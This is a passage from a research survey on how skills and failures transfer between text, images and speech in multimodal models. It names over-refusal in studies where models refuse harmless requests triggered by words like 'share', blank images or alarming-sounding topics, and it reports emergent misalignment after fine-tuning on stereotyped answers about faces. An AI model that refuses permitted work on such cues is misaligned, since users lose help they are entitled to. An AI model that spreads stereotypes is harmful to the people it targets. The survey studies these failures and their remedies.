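| Text only | 47.0 | 64.9 | 52.6 | 72.1 |
| Images with text only | 57.6 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| Three-quarters text, one-quarter images with text | 59.1 | 64.5 | 62.3 | 71.6 |

On the image tests, text training produced 29% as much gain as image training in the smaller model and 57% as much in the larger one. Part of the gain from text training probably came from learning the answer format, as with the single mathematics problem, because on two of the five image tests the models without fine-tuning answered every question with "yes" or every question with "no". Image training lowered the text scores of both models by more than three points.

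Text was most useful when mixed with image examples. Replacing three-quarters of the image examples with text raised the image score by 1.5 points in the 3B model and 7.5 points in the 8B model. A small share of image examples may be enough to connect pictures to skills that the model can learn more efficiently from text.

### Learning to reason from text

Reasoning seems to carry over to images more completely. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*X-Reasoner*, 2025) further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that could already follow instructions, on text alone. They fine-tuned it for four passes over 114,000 written solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming, then used GRPO on about 57,000 mathematics problems. They tested the model after each stage on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult text questions, and MMMU-Pro, a similar set with images.

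| Training | MMLU-Pro, text (%) | MMMU-Pro, images (%) | Average length of answers (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 38.3 | 122 |
| Written solutions | 50.4 | 40.4 | 946 |
| GRPO | 50.3 | 40.6 | 232 |
| Both | 53.3 | 42.5 | 977 |

Together, the two stages raised the score by 5.7 points on text and 4.2 points on images, so the gain on images was about three-quarters as large as the gain on text, even though the training had used no images.

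To test how much the reasoning mattered, Liu and colleagues trained another model on the same questions with only the final answers. Its score on the image test rose by 1.4 points, compared with 2.1 for training on the full solutions. But asking the untrained model to reason before answering had already raised its score from 34.6% to 38.3%, nearly as much as all the later training added. Much of the improvement on images may therefore come from using an existing skill at greater length. That length caused a problem in the medical tests, where about 17% of the answers went on indefinitely until the researchers imposed a limit.

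The subject of the training text also mattered. GRPO on mathematics raised the score on mathematics problems with pictures from 24.7% to 28.1%, while GRPO on medical questions raised it to 26.2%. On questions about medical images, the medical training raised the score from 57.4% to 59.2%, while the mathematics training raised it to 58.4%. These differences are small, but they suggest that some subject knowledge transferred along with a general habit of reasoning.

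By October 2026 researchers could transfer reasoning to a vision-language model without training it. In *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning*, Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) took the changes that reinforcement learning had made to a language model's weights and added them to the language part of a vision-language model. Keeping only the strongest directions of the change in each weight matrix, while preserving the size of the change, worked better than adding all of it in 12 of 15 comparisons. The largest reported advantage was 8.55 percentage points, on MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with pictures. The weaker directions may fit the original language model too closely to be useful in another model.

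### From images back to text

Image training can also help with text, although the evidence conflicts. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a model learned to retrieve information from text, then trained on image versions of the task and later on a mixture of images and text. Its accuracy on unfamiliar text rose from 37.2% to 69.5%. The text-only model had relied almost entirely on the positions of items, a shortcut that image training seems to weaken. The later training also included text, so the images may not account for the whole rise.

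Transfer was weaker for a skill that would seem to need mental pictures. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports tests on a task that is much easier to solve from a picture than from an equivalent description. The vision-language models Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral were not meaningfully better at the text version than matching models without image training. Their internal representations of the layout were typically no better, and sometimes worse.

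In November 2026, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* described evidence that vision-language models use what they learned from images when solving text problems. The researchers found a direction in the representations of ten model configurations that separated vision-language models from their text-only counterparts. Removing this direction affected how the models handled text problems about mental rotation and paper folding more than it affected how they handled problems solvable by manipulating symbols. Even so, a model may come to rely on its image training to solve a problem without solving it any better than before.

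### Stereotypes about faces

Bad habits can also cross between media. Gulati and Raval (*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 photographs of faces, each with a leading question and a racially stereotyped answer. The model saw each example once. To look for emergent misalignment, they tested it on 250 questions about ordinary photographs and 150 text questions about general knowledge and reasoning. A second model scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100.

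| LoRA rank | Image questions | Text questions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |

The original model scored 1.4 on the image questions. Gulati and Raval conclude that text tests may greatly underestimate the damage to a vision-language model. This is a sensible warning for anyone testing such a model, but the experiment does not show that the difference in modality caused the gap.

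The image and text questions differed in content as well as medium. The training examples and the image test both asked the model to comment on a photograph, while many of the text questions asked for facts or reasoning. Misalignment spreads better between similar tasks in text-only models too. A fairer test would replace each photograph with a written description and keep the question. Training another copy of the model on written descriptions of the faces would show whether the gap reversed.

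The scoring rules may widen the gap further, because the judge was instructed to count misdescribing a picture as misalignment, and this error can't occur on text questions. In one published example, the trained model described skydiving in response to an unrelated picture and received a score of 95. That answer is wrong, but a damaged ability to describe pictures is different from a malicious character.

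Training also changed the layers that process images, which aren't used to answer text-only prompts. Some gap would therefore be likely even if everything the language model learned carried over to text.

The scores themselves are high partly because Gulati and Raval kept only the worst of three answers to each question. If a model gives a bad answer with probability p, the chance of at least one in three is

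1 − (1 − p)³

Using the worst of three answers can also enlarge a difference. For example, rates of 20% and 40% would become 49% and 78%. Averaging the three answers instead lowered the image score at rank 128 from 70.7 to 55.2, but the image score remained higher than the text score at every rank, so using the worst answer did not create the gap.

The score of 39.12 ± 1.51 appears both for the rank-8 model trained entirely on harmful answers and for a model whose training data were only 10% harmful. Two different models are very unlikely to match to two decimal places in both the score and its margin of error, so one result probably replaced the other by mistake. Until Gulati and Raval correct or explain the duplicate, neither the large gap at rank 8 nor the claim that 10% harmful data is enough is well supported.

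The more important result is the text score of 41.2 at rank 128, which does not depend on the doubtful figure. Training on photographs made the model misbehave in text-only conversations. However, the study compared this model with the original. Comparing it with a copy trained on harmless answers to the same questions would have shown how much of the score came from fine-tuning itself. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from another dataset lowered the image score from 70.7 to 40.8. Repairs of text models have often looked more complete, but those studies used different measures.

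### Do words and pictures share representations?

Transfer between media is easier to explain if a model represents a thing similarly in words and in pictures. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that well-trained models will converge on equivalent representations, whatever medium they learned from. CLIP's success at classifying pictures by name shows that pictures and words can share representations to a useful degree, but CLIP was trained on pairs of pictures and captions, and the hypothesis also covers models trained without such pairs.

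In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear map could convert one set of representations into the other. Such a map preserves sums, so if an image encoder's vector for "zebra" equals the sum of its vectors for "horse" and "stripes", the same must be true of the text vectors for a linear map to convert all three correctly. They proved that a linear map exists exactly when every relation of this kind in the first set also holds in the second.

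Real encoders did not meet this condition. The researchers collected pictures for 746 concepts and tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text encoders ranked the right concept among their top ten in over 75% of cases, while image encoders did so in under 45%. The two kinds of encoder also scored similarity differently. For example, two street scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.96 as pictures but 0.44 as captions. Across a large set of captioned photographs, similarity scores from an image encoder and a text encoder differed about three times as much as those from two text encoders.

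Gideoni and colleagues expect this gap to persist in larger models because the media contain different information. The caption "green" does not specify a shade, and no conversion can recover it. Some of the analogies seem to be an unfair test of pictures, since a few photographs can hardly represent France as its name does. The argument against exact equivalence is strong, but they grant that weaker forms of the hypothesis probably hold. The effects of training can spread between media without exact equivalence, since the gradients only have to overlap. Similarly, CLIP can classify a photo of a dog if the photo's vector is closer to the vector for "dog" than to those for the other names, even if the distances between words do not match those between pictures.

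The gap still has practical effects. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA on captioned pictures from which they had removed certain concepts, including pizza and umbrellas. Its image encoder had learned to recognise these things, and its language model had learned the words for them. But the combined model named them in only 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. The figures for a smaller model were 1.2% and 84.0%. The newly sighted children in Held's experiment had a similar difficulty.

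But this test requires the exact word, so it can miss partial transfer. The larger model called one pizza a "large, round pie with a crust", which suggests that much of what the image encoder detected reached the language model. Its training had also rewarded other words for similar pictures but never "pizza", which could have made it avoid the word.

Among 37 versions of LLaVA with different image encoders, those whose image and text representations agreed more did better on tasks that vision-language models often fail. On two tests of visual reasoning, agreement made almost no difference. This suggests that the gap between image and text representations matters more for recognising and comparing things than for reasoning about them, though Gideoni and colleagues have not shown that closing it would fix the failures.

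### The gap between text and speech

Language models adapted to speech answer spoken questions less well than the original models answer the same questions in text. Unlike the gap between pictures and captions, this one can hardly be explained by lost information, because a recording contains almost all the information in its transcript. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) found average differences of 5.0 to 26.1 percentage points in four existing systems. Converting the speech to text first and giving it to an ordinary language model reduced the difference to about 2 points.

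They separate two causes, each measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between predictions of the next word:

forgetting = D(original model on text, adapted model on text)

misalignment = D(adapted model on text, adapted model on speech)

An adapted model can lose knowledge (forgetting), or keep it but fail to use it when the question is spoken (misalignment). In models trained from Qwen2.5 3B, misalignment alone accounted for about 75% of the variation in scores on spoken questions, and forgetting alone for about 46%. The two overlap, and forgetting explained little variation beyond what misalignment explained.

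Further training on speech with the standard loss for target words made the misalignment worse. The recordings were audiobooks and conversations, which cover far fewer subjects than the text the original model learned from. Using computer-generated speech on a wider range of subjects reduced the misalignment, but the misalignment still grew with further training.

Changing the training signal worked much better. Cuervo and colleagues trained the adapted model to give the same next-word probabilities after speech input as the original model gave after the transcript. More training with this signal on the same narrow recordings reduced misalignment even on subjects the recordings did not cover. The original model's probabilities show which continuations are plausible, so they pass on more of what it learned from text than a single target word does.

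They then trained models on about 142,000 hours of recordings, adding a small amount of computer-generated speech on the subjects where misalignment was worst. This left a gap of 4.6 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 6.2 points for one with 7 billion. On text, both models scored slightly higher than the originals.

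## Refusals that attach to a single word

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that is easy to detect and usually goes with the right answer, but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. In refusal training, the feature can be as small as the first word of a question. A model that has learned to refuse harmful questions may refuse a harmless one because it starts with the same word as harmful ones it was trained on.

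### Shortcuts in image classifiers and picture questions

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In most of the training pictures, the waterbirds appeared over water and the landbirds over land. The classifiers relied partly on the background, so they often misclassified waterbirds on land. Making the networks larger could worsen this problem. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) mentions similar cases, including a classifier that used surgeons' ink marks to predict which skin lesions were malignant.

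Models that answer questions about pictures can rely on the wording of the question instead of the picture. Yash Goyal and colleagues (2017) noted that in one popular dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", a pattern a model could learn without using the pictures. They therefore gave each question a second, similar picture for which the right answer was different.

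Newer models can also answer some picture questions without the picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a test of five models, including GPT-5.5, in which at least one model answered correctly without the picture on 2,190 of 4,751 questions. Some of these answers were probably guesses. If every question had four options and the five models guessed independently, at least one would be right 76% of the time.

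### Why training favours an easy cue

A single refusal cannot show which words of a request matter. Over many refusals, the words that most requests share receive the most training, unless the model is also trained to answer other requests containing those words. Learning an easy cue also weakens the training signal for harder ones. Suppose a model refuses harmful questions with probability 0.5, then learns a cue that raises this to 0.98. The loss slope, which is one minus this probability, falls from 0.5 to 0.02, so training pushes the model towards recognising harmful content only one twenty-fifth as strongly. Examples where the cue fails still give a strong push, but a large network can memorise them if there are only a few.

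In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), networks learned from data in which several cues predicted the answer equally well. They tended to use colour before orientation. The paper's explanation is that many more weight settings produce a simple rule than a complex one. According to experiments summarised in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), networks may prefer an easy feature even when a harder one predicts better.

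*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as data compression. A rule's total length is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. Suppose a shortcut is right 95% of the time, so correcting it takes 0.286 bits per example, while a perfect rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe. The shortcut's total length is then shorter until there are about 3,500 examples. A shortcut with no exceptions in the training data would stay shorter however much data of the same kind the trainer added.

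### "Share" and "what"

VLGuard is a dataset of pictures and questions that developers use to teach models to refuse. Its training set has about 2,000 pictures. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that every VLGuard question that began with "share" was unsafe and had a refusal as its target answer, while over 80% of the safe questions began with "what".

Chen and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned on a mixture of VLGuard and ordinary data. It refused 4.48% of VLGuard's harmless test questions, but 91.76% when they were reworded to begin with "share". The original LLaVA refused 0.36% with either wording, so the rewording had not simply made the questions sound harmful. A 13-billion-parameter model with the same fine-tuning refused 4.84% before rewording and 92.63% after.

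Fine-tuning on VLGuard also caused over-refusal on questions that had not been reworded. The refusal rate on questions counted as safe in SPA-VL, another safety dataset, rose from 14.72% to 68.68%. The word "share" is unlikely to explain this, because most SPA-VL questions begin with "what", which VLGuard links to answering. The model may have learned to refuse sensitive subjects in general. Some of the questions may also be borderline, since the original model already refused about one in seven.

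The effect of a word depends on the training data. A LLaVA model trained on SPA-VL instead of VLGuard refused about 39% of that dataset's harmless questions, and nearly 79% when the questions were reworded to begin with "what". The same kind of bias can weaken refusals that developers want, so good results on a standard safety test may overstate how safe a model is.

### Blanking out one word

Chen and colleagues checked that the word itself caused the refusals by replacing one word of a question at a time with a blank and measuring how the probability of a refusal changed. One harmless request was "Share the drink type in the image". Blanking "share" made a refusal less likely, and the model answered normally. The topic and the picture were unchanged, so neither was enough to cause the refusal.

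Adding noise to the pictures, blurring them or altering their colours made almost no difference, and the model still refused about 91% of the reworded questions. These changes leave the contents of a picture recognisable, so the result does not show that the model ignored the pictures altogether.

### Unlearning without refusal labels

Chen and colleagues then tried two unlearning methods that do not use refusals as target answers. One was negative preference optimisation (NPO), which penalises unwanted output less and less as it becomes unlikely. The other, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), minimises

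‖M(x) − c·v‖²

Here M(x) is the model's representation of a harmful question and answer in a middle layer, v is a random vector and c sets its length. Training therefore replaces a meaningful representation with noise. Both methods also used harmless examples in training to preserve ordinary behaviour.

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard (% of replies).

| Training | Harmless questions: refused | Harmless, reworded with "share": refused | Harmful questions: refused | Harmful questions: irrelevant reply | Harmful questions: harmful answer |
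|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.36 | 5.66 | 30.09 | 64.25 |
| Refusals as targets | 4.48 | 91.76 | 99.77 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| NPO | 2.51 | 11.69 | 51.09 | 46.42 | 2.49 |
| RMU | 1.25 | 7.56 | 4.75 | 93.96 | 1.29 |

Training that doesn't use refusals as targets has much less opportunity to link the word "share" to refusing. Some link remained, since rewording still multiplied refusals by about five with NPO and six with RMU.

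The main drawback of RMU is that many replies to harmful questions became irrelevant. Only about one reply in 20 was a clear refusal. An irrelevant reply may be harmless, but the user cannot tell from it that the model has declined or why.

The over-refusal score may also understate the damage. If RMU tied "share" to noise rather than to refusal, a harmless question beginning with "share" could get an irrelevant reply, which would not count as a refusal. Accuracy on a standard set of picture questions fell only from 78.53% to 77.04%, so the model had not become generally incoherent, but those questions do not test the effect of "share".

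Unlearning with less data reduced over-refusal further but suppressed fewer harmful answers. When RMU used a random tenth of the safety data, the model refused 1.97% of the reworded questions, but its harmful-response rate on questions in their original wording rose from 1.29% to 7.51%.

### Measuring over-refusal

Tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In one item, the model is shown people playing basketball and asked whether the sentence "Shoot!!" is safe. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with safety training refused to answer.

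Fine-tuning on VLGuard for one and a half passes also made two newer models, which reason before answering, refuse many more harmless requests. LLaVA-CoT's harmful-response rate fell from 58.1% to 0.5%, but its average over-refusal rate on two tests rose from 30.7% to 93.2%. R1-OneVision's over-refusal rate rose from 33.4% to 85.2%. Ordinary picture tests hardly revealed the problem, since LLaVA-CoT's average accuracy fell by only 1.2 points and R1-OneVision's rose by 2.9.

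Refusal rates vary widely among released models. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe pictures containing harmful written instructions. GPT-5 refused 2.8% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 13.9%, Llama 4 Scout 70.3% and GPT-4.1 70.4%. When the instructions were harmless, GPT-4.1 refused 0.6% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 12.7%.

A low refusal rate on this test is not necessarily good, because the ideal reply is a partial refusal, which the scoring counts as a refusal. It describes the picture, warns about the text and withholds dangerous details. Only 0.2% of GPT-4.1's replies met this standard, so nearly all its refusals were unhelpful. GPT-5 met it in only 2.2% of replies, because it usually described the picture without the required caution. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5's reasoning version to give safe,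 helpful answers where possible instead of simply refusing. This training may explain part of the difference from GPT-4.1, though the two models differ in many other ways.

Adding a blank image to a harmless text request can cause a model to refuse it. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports how often models refused 1,319 harmless text requests, sent alone or with irrelevant content added.

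| Model | Request alone (%) | With a blank picture (%) | With extra text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 40.0 | 74.1 | 43.5 |
| Kimi-VL | 5.8 | 23.0 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.5 | 15.6 | 29.6 |

In the first two models, a blank picture raised refusals much more than extra text did, so the presence of a picture seems to act as a cue. Gemma refused more with extra text than with the picture, so input length may matter more for that model. The blank picture also raised refusals of harmful requests, from 71.0% to 89.2% in Kimi-VL.

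Over-refusal can also depend on the subject. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely over-refuse prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. It also reports that on coding tests related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more. Separate classifiers can block a request even if the model would answer it. Anthropic says the classifiers protecting Fable 5.1 still block some harmless uses, so testing the model alone would underestimate how often users are refused.

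### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

Adding harmless examples to refusal training should reduce over-refusal, but the effect depends on which examples are added. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from harmful training requests while keeping as much of the other wording as possible. After training on refusals alone, a Llama 3 model refused all these harmless versions. When training also gave substantial weight to ordinary harmless instructions, the model still refused 71.4% of them. The rate fell to 45.4% as further rewriting made the requests less like the originals, which shows a generalisation gradient over wording.

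Replacing about 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 matched harmless requests with helpful answers cut the model's refusal rate on school mathematics questions from 95.75% to 0.99%. The difference depended on the training method, since neither set caused refusals of mathematics questions under reinforcement learning. Of harmless questions that sound alarming, the model refused 16.8% before training, 99.9% after training with the ordinary instructions and 59.2% after training with the matched requests. It also gave more harmful answers with the matched requests, 8.0% instead of 1.4% on one test.

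The gradient kernel helps explain why matched examples are useful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that the kernel between harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful stayed high throughout refusal training, so a step towards refusing one also made refusing the other more likely. Before refusal training, the researchers therefore trained the model to represent 500 harmful and 250 harmless prompts differently, with two or three passes over the data. On a separate set of harmless prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 66% to 29%, with almost no loss of safety. Adding harmless prompts from the same source directly to the refusal training lowered the rate only to 47%.

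Another remedy is to ask the user what they mean. In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), a model refused 24.6% of harmless requests before it was trained to do this. After training, it refused 19.7% if the training penalised such refusals and 33.5% if it did not. A question is less final than a refusal, but the user still has to reply before getting an answer.

### Pairs with one difference

A contrasting pair is two examples that differ only in the feature that should change the answer. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ContraSafe-VL*, made 10,115 such pairs by editing pictures. The examples in each pair share a question, which is harmful with one picture and harmless with the other. Some edits made a picture safe and others made it unsafe, so that signs of editing would not become a new shortcut.

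One part of their loss adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO) to compare how strongly the model prefers the same answer with each picture:

loss = −log σ(β[r(y; m, q) − r(y; m′, q)])

Here y is the right answer to question q with picture m, m′ is the contrasting picture, and r is the log probability ratio used in DPO. In a simple model that adds up feature weights, the word "share" contributes equally to both values of r and cancels out, so this loss does not change the word's weight and would not remove an existing link between "share" and refusing. Ordinary training on both examples can weaken that link, because "share" occurs once with a refusal and once with a helpful answer.

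Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B for one pass over 20,000 of the examples, then for one pass over all 53,101, including the pairs. The resulting model had an average safety score of 96.9% and an over-refusal rate of 6.3%. The balance between safety and over-refusal was worse when they left out the pairs or replaced the contrasting picture with a random crop of the original. The benefit therefore seems to come from changing the relevant part of the picture, not just from comparing two pictures.

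Pairs also help with other kinds of training and with testing. *SafetyPairs* (2025) uses over 1,500 pairs of pictures and finds that they help small safety classifiers learn from few examples. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) describes 57 pairs of requests with the same picture, in which changing one word makes a safe request unsafe. A model trained to ignore single words would fail this test. *A²Safe* (2026) therefore trains on both edits that should leave the model's decision unchanged, such as harmless rephrasing, and edits that change an important detail and should reverse the decision.
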